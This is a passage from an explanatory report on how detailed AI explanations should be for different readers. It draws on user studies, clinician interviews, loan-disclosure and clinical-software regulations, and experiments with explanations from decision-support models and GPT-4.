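| Forward simulation | Faithful and sparse explanations work equally well, and better than the others | Faithful explanations were significantly better only than those both sparse and robust |
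| Forward simulation under time pressure | Sparse explanations work best | No significant differences |

The simulation predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven were significant in the study with people, and none was significant in the opposite direction.

The result for forbidden features is the clearest. The model in that task had ten features, and the forbidden one often had only a small influence. Faithful explanations usually gave nine or ten non-zero numbers, so they included it, while an explanation with two non-zero numbers could easily leave it out, so that people could not find it. The sparse explanations were also misleading, because they gave the omitted features a value of zero. One participant noticed that the forbidden feature had a zero even in practice cases where the correct answer was that the model had used it, and began to doubt the researcher's advice.

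Length did not solve every problem, either. Four participants checked whether the forbidden feature had the smallest number in the list, when they should have checked whether its number was zero. Someone making the same mistake with the loan table might decide that −0.04 was too small to count.

The sparse explanations did worse than the robust ones in counterfactual simulation, but a refused applicant may still need only a few factors, because the applicant's task is different. The researchers changed a feature chosen at random, and an explanation with two non-zero numbers often gave no useful information about it, whereas an applicant can choose to change one of the two listed features. The content of the robust explanations may also have contributed little to their advantage. Many people who saw them worked out good rules from the practice cases and ignored the explanation, perhaps because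 it never changed.

Forward simulation tested how hard extra numbers are to use, but not how much people can learn from a fuller explanation. The model in this task used very few features at a time, so a sparse explanation was already accurate. The researchers lengthened it by replacing zeros with other numbers, chosen to keep the explanation's overall accuracy the same. The longer list required more arithmetic without adding information. When the hospital patient's explanation goes from three lines to ten, by contrast, every added line is a real contribution.

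Nofshin and colleagues report that sparse explanations beat faithful ones under time pressure (p < 0.01), and suggest that this could explain why earlier studies disagreed about the value of short explanations. Their table of results shows no significant difference across all participants. The reported advantage probably applies only to the better-scoring half of each group. In that half, 13 of the 17 predicted differences appeared, and it is hard to reach that total without counting this one.

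Results from the better half need caution because dropping the lower scores leaves about five people in a typical group and makes the remaining scores more alike, so differences between groups look clearer than they would among ordinary users. The time-pressure result is plausible but needs a larger study. If it holds for nurses, ward staff might want a shorter explanation during an emergency than during a morning review, even for the same patient and decision.

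### What to measure for each purpose

An experiment can favour the wrong length if it measures the wrong outcome. In spring 2025, 20 specialists met for Dagstuhl Seminar 25142 to discuss how to evaluate explanations. Stumpf, Teso and Daly report on the meeting in *Explainability in Focus*. They start from the purposes that Liao and colleagues had listed, but criticise the accompanying criteria for paying too little attention to people, and add others such as mental effort, satisfaction and appropriate reliance. Their recommendations are based on expert opinion rather than experiments.

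When the reader's task is to improve a model, explanations should be judged mainly by whether people who see them improve the model more than people who don't, and less by whether those people are satisfied. One of the seminar's examples is a model that sorts tumour images into five types. Experts would check its answers on 20 images and correct the wrong ones, of which there would be about three. The developers would then retrain the model on the corrections and measure its accuracy again. A long explanation that annoyed the experts could still be the best choice if it helped them find faults.

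For auditing, the seminar recommends measuring how well the auditor understands the system, whether the explanations are faithful and stable, and how many of the model's cases they cover. Stumpf and colleagues consider reliance irrelevant here, since an auditor doesn't follow the model's advice. They expect explanations of the whole model to be the most useful, but think explanations of single decisions can give the first sign of a problem. An auditor would need explanations for many applicants to learn how a hiring model behaves in general from single decisions. Completeness for an auditor therefore depends partly on how many cases the explanations cover, and a longer explanation of one case can't replace explanations of others.

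Stumpf and colleagues also warn that no explanation of a model can reveal certain faults. For example, a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so even a complete explanation of its loan model would show how the model reached each refusal, but not whether the refusal was a mistake.

In the decision-support example, a nurse has one free bed in intensive care. The nurse first chooses a patient without help, then sees the model's ranking and makes a final choice. Some nurses would see no explanation, some would see counterfactuals, and others would see which features made one patient more urgent than another. The model would be right in 80% of cases. The researchers would measure over-reliance and report performance separately for the model's right and wrong recommendations. Forward simulation, the main test in much of the research described earlier, would be optional.

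The seminar's design compares kinds of explanation and does not vary their length, but researchers could easily adapt it by giving one group three contributions and another group ten.

### Four reasons for a refused loan

Legal disclosure rules also vary with the intended reader. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this rule, sets no fixed number of reasons. It advises, without citing evidence, that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

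Four reasons is not a strict maximum. A lender that uses a credit scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. The reasons must also be the ones the system actually used, even if their connection with repayment is unclear, as in the CFPB's example of the age of the applicant's car.

Lenders have some freedom in choosing which reasons count as principal. They may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed, and list the factors with the largest shortfalls. The two methods can produce different lists. The invented loan table uses the average for all applicants, so debt comes first with a shortfall of 0.8 and missed payments come second with 0.6. Suppose people who only just passed had average payment records but also tended to have high debts, with an average contribution of −0.5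 from debt. Compared with them, the applicant's shortfall is 0.3 for debt and still 0.6 for missed payments, so missed payments move ahead of debt.

With either method, the notice would be short enough to read but might not help the applicant much. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" when it means that the applicant has not lived at an address for long enough. It could send the applicant in the table a notice that lists debt, missed payments, time in the current job and the size of the loan, without mentioning that fixing either the debt or the missed payments would be enough. A counterfactual would be shorter and would help the applicant more.

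The notice would also omit sex, because a contribution of −0.04 is not a principal reason. Four reasons may be enough for a person planning another application, but a compliance officer could read thousands of such notices and never find the forbidden feature.

### Reviewing the basis of clinical advice

American rules for clinical software have a different aim. Under a 2016 law, decision support software does not count as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that health professionals can review the basis of its recommendations themselves and do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The agency issued it on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month.

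The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, which data they used, and which patient information the software needs. It does not suggest how many factors an explanation should list, but it does recommend showing professionals relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values. For the invented patient, this could mean a warning that the lactate result is missing, which a list of contributions might not show.

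A developer who put all the recommended information on one screen could easily overwhelm a doctor. To avoid this, the FDA also recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making the rest available. For a refused loan, by contrast, the CFPB advises stopping at about four reasons.

Urgent decisions are an exception. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. It adds that people are more likely to over-rely on automated advice when they must act quickly. A shorter explanation may be easier to read in an emergency, but software that warns that a patient is about to deteriorate would probably still fail the criterion, and the FDA would regulate it as a device.

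According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA had already excluded time-critical software in its 2022 guidance, under a different criterion. The law firm notes that the agency has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A risk score that a nurse checks once a shift might or might not count.

### Thirty-one facts about the model

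A separate American rule called for far more information, but about the model rather than each patient. ONC (2024), the federal office that oversees certification of health record software, revised its requirements for decision support in January 2024. *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, from Health IT Answers, reports that the aim was to give clinical users a consistent set of basic information for judging whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe. Certified software supported care at more than 96% of American hospitals.

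The rule listed 31 "source attributes", which developers of certified software have had to make available for predictive tools since January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes what they cover:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how its developers tested it and how well it performs
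- how they will maintain and monitor it

A nurse deciding whom to see first is unlikely to read 31 facts about a risk score. Those facts are more useful to someone deciding whether the hospital should buy the tool or keep using it. That person may also need to know whether the model was trained on patients similar to the hospital's, which can't be learned from a list of how much each input contributed to one patient's score.

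ONC proposed removing these requirements in December 2025. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The lack of demonstrated utility would be a stronger objection if clinicians treating patients were the only intended readers. The value for a hospital's buyers and auditors would have to be assessed by finding out whether the information led them to reject or correct unsuitable tools.

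The office completed the repeal in October 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final rule eliminates the requirements, often called "model cards". ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on October 28 and takes effect 60 days later, except for some provisions that take effect on January 1, 2027. In early December 2026, the 31 attributes are therefore still formally required, but only for a few more weeks. Developers may still publish the information voluntarily, and the repeal does not affect how many contributions they show for each patient.

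The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also distinguishes between readers. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers systems for credit scoring and emergency patient triage, among others. Like the American phrase "principal reasons", "main elements" permits a short explanation without fixing its length, so a bank or hospital still has to decide how many factors to include.

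## What clinicians ask to be shown

Doctors have complained since at least the 1980s that explanations of computer diagnoses are too short. Computer scientists in Ljubljana were then building diagnostic programs from hospital records and asking local specialists to judge them. Some of the programs used decision trees, which explain a diagnosis with one short rule. Others used a naive Bayesian classifier, which lists how every feature counts for or against the diagnosis. In *Semi-Naive Bayesian Classifier* (1991), Kononenko reported that doctors preferred the list.

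### One rule or all the evidence

Suppose one in eight patients who come to a clinic with a cough has pneumonia. A new patient has crackles in the lungs, a fever and fast breathing, but has normal oxygen saturation and is under 40.

To build a decision tree, a program finds the feature that best separates past patients with pneumonia from those without it, and uses that feature to split the patients into two groups. It then repeats the search within each group. If the tree splits on crackles first and fever second, a new patient with both follows the "crackles" branch, then the "fever" branch, to a diagnosis. The explanation is this path, written as the rule "if the patient has crackles and a fever, the diagnosis is pneumonia." Lower branches depend on only a few past patients and may reflect chance, so the program usually removes them. This is called pruning, and it tends to make the tree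 more accurate on new patients. It also shortens the rules.

A naive Bayesian classifier starts from how common the diagnosis is and adjusts that figure for each finding separately. The evidence that a finding V gives for a diagnosis C, in bits, is

log₂ P(C|V) − log₂ P(C)

Here P(C) is the share of all patients who have the diagnosis, and P(C|V) is the share among patients with that finding. One bit in favour means the diagnosis is twice as common among patients with the finding as among all patients, and one bit against means half as common.

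| Finding | Share of such patients with pneumonia | Evidence for pneumonia (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Crackles | 1 in 2 | +2 |
| Fever | 1 in 4 | +1 |
| Fast breathing | 1 in 4 | +1 |
| Normal oxygen saturation | 1 in 16 | −1 |
| Age under 40 | 1 in 16 | −1 |

The findings give four bits for pneumonia and two against, a net of two bits in favor. Each net bit doubles the starting figure of one in eight, so the score is 0.50. The same calculation for "no pneumonia" gives 0.42, so the program chooses pneumonia. The method is called "naive" because it treats the findings as independent of one another once the diagnosis is known. If fever and fast breathing usually occur together, it counts some of the same evidence twice.

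*Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis*, a later overview by Kononenko, prints a real explanation of this kind for a patient with a broken hip. The program correctly predicted a recovery without complications. Its explanation has 15 lines, which add up to about 2.0 bits for the prediction and 1.0 against. The three largest items all favour the prediction, so a top-three list would have left out all the evidence against it, including the type of fracture.

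Kononenko writes that the doctors found the list more natural because they diagnose in a similar way, by adding up the evidence for and against. They also liked that it used all the available information. They found the trees interesting and useful as general knowledge about a disease, but they preferred the list for explaining one patient's diagnosis.

In the pneumonia example, the tree's two-condition rule is a complete explanation, because the tree never used the patient's breathing, oxygen saturation or age. The doctors were objecting to the model as much as to its explanation. This is a problem for the argument that developers should build sparse models so that short explanations can be complete. A doctor may understand such a model perfectly and still reject it because it ignores findings that seem relevant.

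### The evidence behind the early reports

The published evidence for this preference is thin. Kononenko's 1991 paper does not give the number of doctors or describe how he collected their opinions. In the acknowledgements he thanks three specialists for help that included judging the explanations. *Successive Naive Bayesian Classifier* (Kononenko, 1993) repeats the finding without adding figures.

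In *Induction of decision trees and Bayesian classification*, Zelič, Kononenko and colleagues give more detail, but about only one doctor. They used 118 records of sports injuries, each with up to 49 features, to train programs that chose among 30 groups of diagnoses. The doctor liked the naive Bayesian explanations and thought the decision trees ignored significant information about the patient. But the naive Bayesian classifier was also more accurate than the best tree, at 69% compared with 63%, and at 70% compared with 47% on 20 new patients. The doctor may have liked the explanations partly because the diagnoses were better.

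*Selected techniques for data mining in medicine* (Lavrač, 1999) describes a specialist's preference that accuracy can't explain. Researchers had built decision trees for the early diagnosis of rheumatic diseases. The trees were significantly more accurate than specialists, but one specialist complained that they "didn't tell enough". The researchers explained that they had pruned the trees to improve accuracy, and invited the specialist to put some of the branches back. The specialist preferred the larger trees, although they were less accurate.

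This is the clearest of the early reports because the specialist compared longer and shorter versions of the same kind of model, though it again concerns only one person. It also shows that adding the factors a doctor asks for can make a model worse. The developers might have satisfied the specialist without losing accuracy by keeping the pruned tree and displaying the patient's other findings beside it, but nobody seems to have tried this.

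### More of the patient's factors

Later researchers interviewed clinicians from more specialties and asked broader questions. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues spoke to ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were senior, half were still in training, and all knew something about machine learning. The researchers asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm for a cardiac arrest they had not expected, and the emergency clinicians to imagine a patient who looked well but whom the software had ranked as high-risk.

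Clinicians in both departments wanted to know which features had produced the prediction, so that they could compare them with their own judgement. They also needed to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. But they asked only for the features that mattered most. For example, the researchers note that age may be important to the model but is not worth displaying if the doctor would do the same for a patient of any age.

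For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, from fields including general practice, surgery, radiology and cancer care, and showed them a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a set of rules for a simple example. Most preferred the feature attribution because they could take it in at a glance, though two said they already knew this type of explanation. Its simplicity also made some suspicious. One found it "not believable" for a complicated decision, and another asked whether things were really that simple. Listing more features might reduce this doubt, but the explanation would still present the decision as a sum of separate effects.

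Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, tested very short explanations on eight doctors at two German epilepsy centres. The doctors read ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness, because of an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure (one that resembles epilepsy but has a psychological cause). For each case they rated three explanations written as arguments:

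- two features that supported the diagnosis
- changes to the patient's features that would have led to each of the other two diagnoses
- features that ruled out each of the other two diagnoses

The doctors gave the first kind of explanation moderate ratings for completeness and the other two low ratings. Most would not have used any of them to explain a case to a colleague. The second and third kinds scored lower than the first even though they could name up to four features, two for each alternative diagnosis, so the doctors may not simply have wanted more features.

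The doctors' own explanations were often just as short. Many wrote only that the case was typical of the diagnosis, or that nothing pointed to another one. A colleague can fill in the details of a "typical" seizure from experience, so that description may tell them more than a pair of symptoms would.

The ratings also measured medical justification rather than how much of the model's reasoning an explanation covered. Liedeker and colleagues asked whether an explanation contained the most important features to justify the diagnosis, which a doctor would judge from medical knowledge. They had replaced some of the features that mattered most to the model because medical experts did not consider them relevant to the diagnosis. A doctor who called an explanation incomplete was therefore comparing it with a good medical argument, and even a full list of the model's features might not have met that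 standard.

### Other kinds of information

Much of what clinicians ask for is not in the list of contributions at all, however long it is.

Clinicians in Toronto, particularly those in intensive care, wanted to see how the patient's condition had changed before an alert. A contribution of +0.9 from respiratory rate does not show whether the patient's breathing has been fast for days or has sped up in the last hour. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of what hospital staff thought of software that explained its output, and found that staff could interpret explanations more easily when the display also included relevant information about the patient.

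**Certainty.** The clinicians in Toronto wanted to know how certain a model was about each prediction, and said that its overall accuracy was not enough. Some suggested that the software should issue an alert only when the model was very certain, since staff who receive too many alarms begin to ignore them. The Dutch clinicians also wanted to see the model's certainty. The epilepsy doctors said they wouldn't use the explanations in practice, partly because they had been given no information about how reliable the predictions or explanations were. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, certainty was also the top-rated criterion for people deciding a case.

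**Training data and limits.** Röber and colleagues report that Cai and colleagues (2019) interviewed pathologists about software that helps diagnose prostate cancer. The pathologists asked what data the software had learned from and whether its decisions tended to be cautious or liberal. In five of the 11 Dutch interviews, clinicians brought up the training data, the testing or similar background without being asked. The clinicians in Toronto wanted to know when a model might fail, for instance because it lacked part of a patient's history. They could accept an inaccurate model if they understood why it was inaccurate.

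Several of these facts were among the 31 that the American rule required developers to disclose. This gives some support to the view that the rule served clinicians as well as buyers, though the interviews don't show that anyone would read all 31. A doctor needs most of this information only once, when starting to use the software.

**Medical evidence.** One clinician in the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed already worked with a score that predicts deterioration, but would have been more inclined to use it if there had been a peer-reviewed study of it. Three of eight Dutch clinicians said they would trust a device once it had been tested, certified and approved, much as they trust laboratory equipment without knowing how it works. For them, good evidence might partly replace an explanation of each result.

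Clinicians also want help deciding what to do next. Those in Toronto hoped an explanation would suggest a test or treatment, and Van Dort and colleagues found that staff also wanted information they could act on. But the contributions to a score can't be read as instructions, as the earlier example of a drug that slows breathing showed.

The table applies these requests to the invented hospital patient, whose score comes from ten contributions.

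| Request | Example | Would listing all ten contributions supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| More of the factors the model used | Blood pressure lowered the score by 0.4 | Yes |
| Trends and readings | Respiratory rate rose from 16 to 28 in four hours | No |
| Certainty | How far the estimate of 50% could be wrong | No |
| Training data and limits | The model learned from very few patients with kidney disease | No |
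| Medical evidence | A published study of the score in similar hospitals | No |
| What to do next | Repeat the lactate test | No |

If doctors ask for "more information" and a developer responds by lengthening the list, that satisfies only the first request. That request also had the weakest support in the later interviews, where clinicians mostly wanted to see the main factors. However, none of these studies tested whether clinicians would have wanted the full list after learning what a short one had left out.

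### Requests for less

Clinicians also object to long or complicated explanations. Van Dort and colleagues found that hospital staff preferred concise, high-level information and simple plots that they could interpret quickly. Staff had trouble reading plots of SHAP values, a method that seven of the 16 studies used. This complaint is partly about how the plots look rather than how much they contain. Colour coding and grouping similar features both made explanations easier to interpret. Grouping also shortens a list without dropping anything from the total.

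A concise explanation can be shown alongside others. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and doctors at two American university health systems. Their study is the closest to the invented hospital example because its model predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The model had 55 features, each measured at several times. Participants saw five realistic but artificial high-risk patients, each with three kinds of explanation.

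| Explanation | What it contained | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The features with the largest contributions | 5.6 features |
| Counterfactual | Changes that would have taken the patient out of the high-risk group | 3.8 features |
| Rule | Conditions sufficient to keep the patient in that group | 3.8 conditions |

All three kinds of explanation increased participants' trust in the model and their sense of understanding it, and feature attributions had the largest effects. Participants generally preferred concise versions to detailed ones, but nearly half wanted to see several kinds together. They seem to have wanted more kinds of information with fewer items in each.

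The attributions were also the longest of the three on average, so their advantage may have come partly from the additional features. Participants could look at a table of the patient's readings over time, which contained every feature in any of the explanations. A short explanation may be enough for a nurse who also has the readings, but not for one who has only the score.

Some of the epilepsy doctors wanted additions such as graphics and statistics about similar patients, while others feared that too much information would overload them or discourage them from using the software. Liedeker and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Grando and colleagues in which clinicians sometimes preferred fewer explanations for a patient's unexpected response to treatment. Even the clinicians in Toronto, who asked for many kinds of information, wanted explanations to be concise. One senior intensive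 care clinician wanted to see the model's equation and weights, but said they would not help if they were too detailed.

The interviews can't show how much information is too much. Tonekaboni and colleagues asked clinicians about one type of information at a time, for example whether it would help to see the measurements that had most influenced the model. Clinicians can easily say yes to each type when nothing has to be left out to make room for it.

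### Role, seniority and urgency

Brown and colleagues found that, after seeing the explanations, doctors considered them more important than nurses did. They suggest that the two groups may use explanations differently in their work. In Toronto, tasks also differed by department. Emergency clinicians wanted help deciding which patient needed attention, and a few important features could direct them to the right person. Intensive care staff were more interested in what had changed, because they already knew why their patients were there and an explanation that repeated it would have wasted their time.

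The epilepsy doctors suggested giving less experienced colleagues more detailed explanations. Clinicians in a study that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed also thought that software for intensive care admission decisions would be most useful to younger doctors, who might otherwise overlook something. Both groups were giving opinions about what other people need. In Allahyari and Lavesson's experiment, however, students found larger models easier to understand when the students were expected to know the subject. Inexperienced doctors may therefore find long explanations hardest to use, even though they may have the most to learn from them.

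The interviews in Toronto show no simple pattern by seniority. One junior clinician said a number would carry less weight in a decision if its meaning was unclear. One senior clinician assumed that if something was on a computer, somebody had already worked it out. But the clinician who wanted to see the equation was also senior, and with five people in each group, such differences may be purely individual.

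In these studies, time pressure has the most consistent effect on which explanations clinicians want. Clinicians in Toronto thought examples of similar patients could help with a difficult diagnosis, but did not want them in emergency or intensive care. Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals and examples of similar patients would overload intensive care staff, who have very little time to act. Two of ten Dutch clinicians said a large set of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot, although rules could be helpful in research. In another of the reviewed studies, a member of a children's intensive care team worried about the "mental gymnastics" of interpreting an explanation at three in the morning.

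Some people want explanations immediately, even in urgent work. *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (Hicks, Storås and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 54 people who worked in medicine, from eight countries, about software that finds growths in images of the bowel. Coloured maps showed which areas of an image had influenced the software's answer. Most participants wanted these explanations both during the procedure and afterwards, but one wrote that doctors do not have time to check an explanation during a colonoscopy, and another wanted explanations for research but not for clinical work.

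A coloured map is quicker to check than a list of numbers, so this result does not show that doctors would read ten contributions while operating an endoscope. The participants also disagreed about which of two kinds of map was more helpful, with an agreement score of 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A design based on the average preference would therefore suit many of them badly.

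How much detail clinicians need also depends on whether they agree with the model. Kononenko expected doctors to ask for further explanation mainly when a diagnosis surprised them, and a senior emergency clinician in Toronto said that an unexplained conflict between the model and the hospital's protocol would make staff nervous. A nurse who already thinks the invented patient is getting worse may need only the score. If the patient looks well to the nurse, three alarming factors may not be enough to decide whether the nurse or the model is wrong. The epilepsy doctors similarly objected to receiving the same type of explanation for every case, simple or ambiguous. No fixed number of lines would suit all these situations, which is one reason to let readers open further detail when they need it.

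## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Clinicians may express doubts about a computer's advice and still follow it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) attributes this observation to a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues. To decide how long an explanation should be, researchers therefore have to measure whether it improves doctors' and nurses' decisions, and not rely on interviews and ratings alone.

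Most of these experiments compare a prediction alone with a prediction plus an explanation, so they test the effect of having any explanation at all. To learn whether a nurse needs three lines about the invented hospital patient or all ten, researchers would have to keep the prediction the same and vary only how much of the explanation people see.

### A three-level explanation for trauma teams

*An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) presents explanations for a model that predicts coagulopathy, a disorder in which the blood doesn't clot properly, in people with serious injuries. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, and it uses information available in the first ten minutes of hospital care. The explanations have three levels. The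 first lists the most important evidence for and against the prediction. The second describes intermediate conditions that the model infers, such as how much oxygen is reaching the tissues. The third shows how each piece of evidence affected those inferences.

The first level is a truncated explanation whose length varies from patient to patient. The software calculates how much the prediction would change without each piece of evidence, then lowers its threshold until the list includes at least half of the evidence. In one example, a patient had an 11% risk, with four findings that supported the raised risk, including blood in the chest, and three that counted against it, including the absence of a long bone fracture. A list of the three most alarming factors would have left out the reassuring evidence.

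Sixteen experienced clinicians assessed ten real cases, first without the model and then with it. They saw only the prediction for half the cases, and both the prediction and the explanation for the other half. The explanation made no significant difference to their trust in the prediction (p = 0.82) or to how useful they found it for confirming (p = 0.36) or revising (p = 0.81) their own assessment.

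For patients with coagulopathy, clinicians rated the risk higher when they saw the explanation (p = 0.048). For the other patients, the explanation did not significantly lower the ratings (p = 0.98). Kyrimi and colleagues give only p-values for these comparisons, and with several tests, a result just under the usual threshold of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The clinicians' planned actions stayed the same in every case.

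Participants rated 65% of the explanations as clear, but most also found them very wordy. They liked the first level and thought the third was too complicated. The experiment varied only whether participants saw an explanation, and nobody saw the first level alone, so the results can't show whether that short list would have worked better on its own.

The study also can't show whether an explanation protects clinicians from bad advice, because the researchers chose only cases that the model got right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their accuracy.

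### An interactive display in nephrology and obstetrics

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, a system in use at Chinese hospitals that estimates the risk of death for dialysis patients and of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. Clinicians using AICare had far more detail available. Its screen includes a graph of the patient's risk over time, a searchable list of every feature in order of importance, a summary written by a language model, and a comparison with other patients.

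Sixteen participants, including doctors, nurses and medical students, assessed five cases with AICare and five with a plain digital summary of the patient's data. About half used AICare first. Because the study compared the whole tool with no tool, any effect could have come from the prediction, the graph, the list or the summary.

Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for only the eight participants from one nephrology department, who each judged five cases with AICare and five without it. They were right in 29 of 40 cases with AICare (72.5%) and 25 of 40 without it (62.5%), a difference that was not significant (p = 0.619). With AICare, the five senior clinicians' accuracy rose from 56% to 80% and the three junior clinicians' fell from 73% to 60%, but neither change was significant. The model alone was right in 80% of these cases.

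Confidence and perceived workload changed more clearly. Across all sixteen participants, average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.7 on a five-point scale (p = 0.018), and perceived workload fell from 47 to 42 out of 100 (p = 0.023). The fuller display did not significantly slow the 12 participants with complete screen recordings, who averaged 118 seconds per case with AICare and 113 without it. However, several participants found the risk graph cluttered when it showed many measurements at once.

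### Explanations of a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a much larger randomised experiment, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, to test whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. Malcom and Smith describe it in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

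Each participant assessed two cases without a model and six with one. The model was reasonably accurate in three of the six, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely if the patient was 80 or older. Half of the participants saw only the model's ratings, while the other half also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

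| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without a model (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have made up for the average loss of 11.3 points.

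This experiment, too, varied only whether doctors saw an explanation, and the result may apply more to heatmaps than to detail in general. For patients over 80, a heatmap could highlight areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. To recognise the bias, a doctor had to notice this and work out that the model was using the bones as a sign of age. With a larger or more detailed map, the doctor would still have had to make that inference. A single line reading "age over 80, +0.9" might have revealed the fault more easily.

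Heatmaps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, reported in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap also showed which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not significant. The study was one of only eight (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

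The kind of explanation clinicians get may affect their decisions more than whether they get one. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, radiologists in a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues were more accurate when explanations pointed to features of the image they were reading than when explanations referred to typical examples.

### Short and long answers from a language model

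Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, come closest to comparing short explanations with long ones. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group worked alone, and the others saw answers from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023:

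- a short answer, which gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a brief reason for each
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis

| Type of answer | Radiologists | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone (percentage points, with 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
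| Five diagnoses | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw short answers (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points better than those who saw a list of five diagnoses (3.2 to 16.3). Length alone cannot explain these differences, because the list was the longest text and produced the smallest gain.

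GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (16 of the 20 cases) than when it gave a short answer (15), so radiologists could have done better simply by agreeing with it. Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways, with conflicting results. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the odds of a radiologist answering correctly were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with a short answer.

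Spitzer and colleagues then looked only at cases in which all three types of answer were right or all three were wrong. On these cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with five diagnoses, 89.6% with short answers and 77.6% alone, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. They point out that this check drops the cases in which the type of answer could matter most. It is still the more direct comparison, because everyone in it received equally good advice.

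The experiment set no time limit per case. After adjustment for decision time, the length of the model's text and the length of the radiologists' answers, the gain from step-by-step reasoning over working alone was 4.6 points (1.0 to 8.1).

These results don't apply directly to a list of contributions because a longer text from a language model is not necessarily a more complete explanation, as was also true in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Current models also make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, which could change how closely radiologists read their answers.

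### Adding detail in steps and changing the layout

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports an experiment that increased the amount of detail in steps. It asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images in five stages of ten images each. They worked alone in the first stage and saw the software's diagnosis in the second. The third stage added a probability for each possible diagnosis, the fourth added the tumour's suspected location, and the fifth marked areas of high and low confidence within that location.

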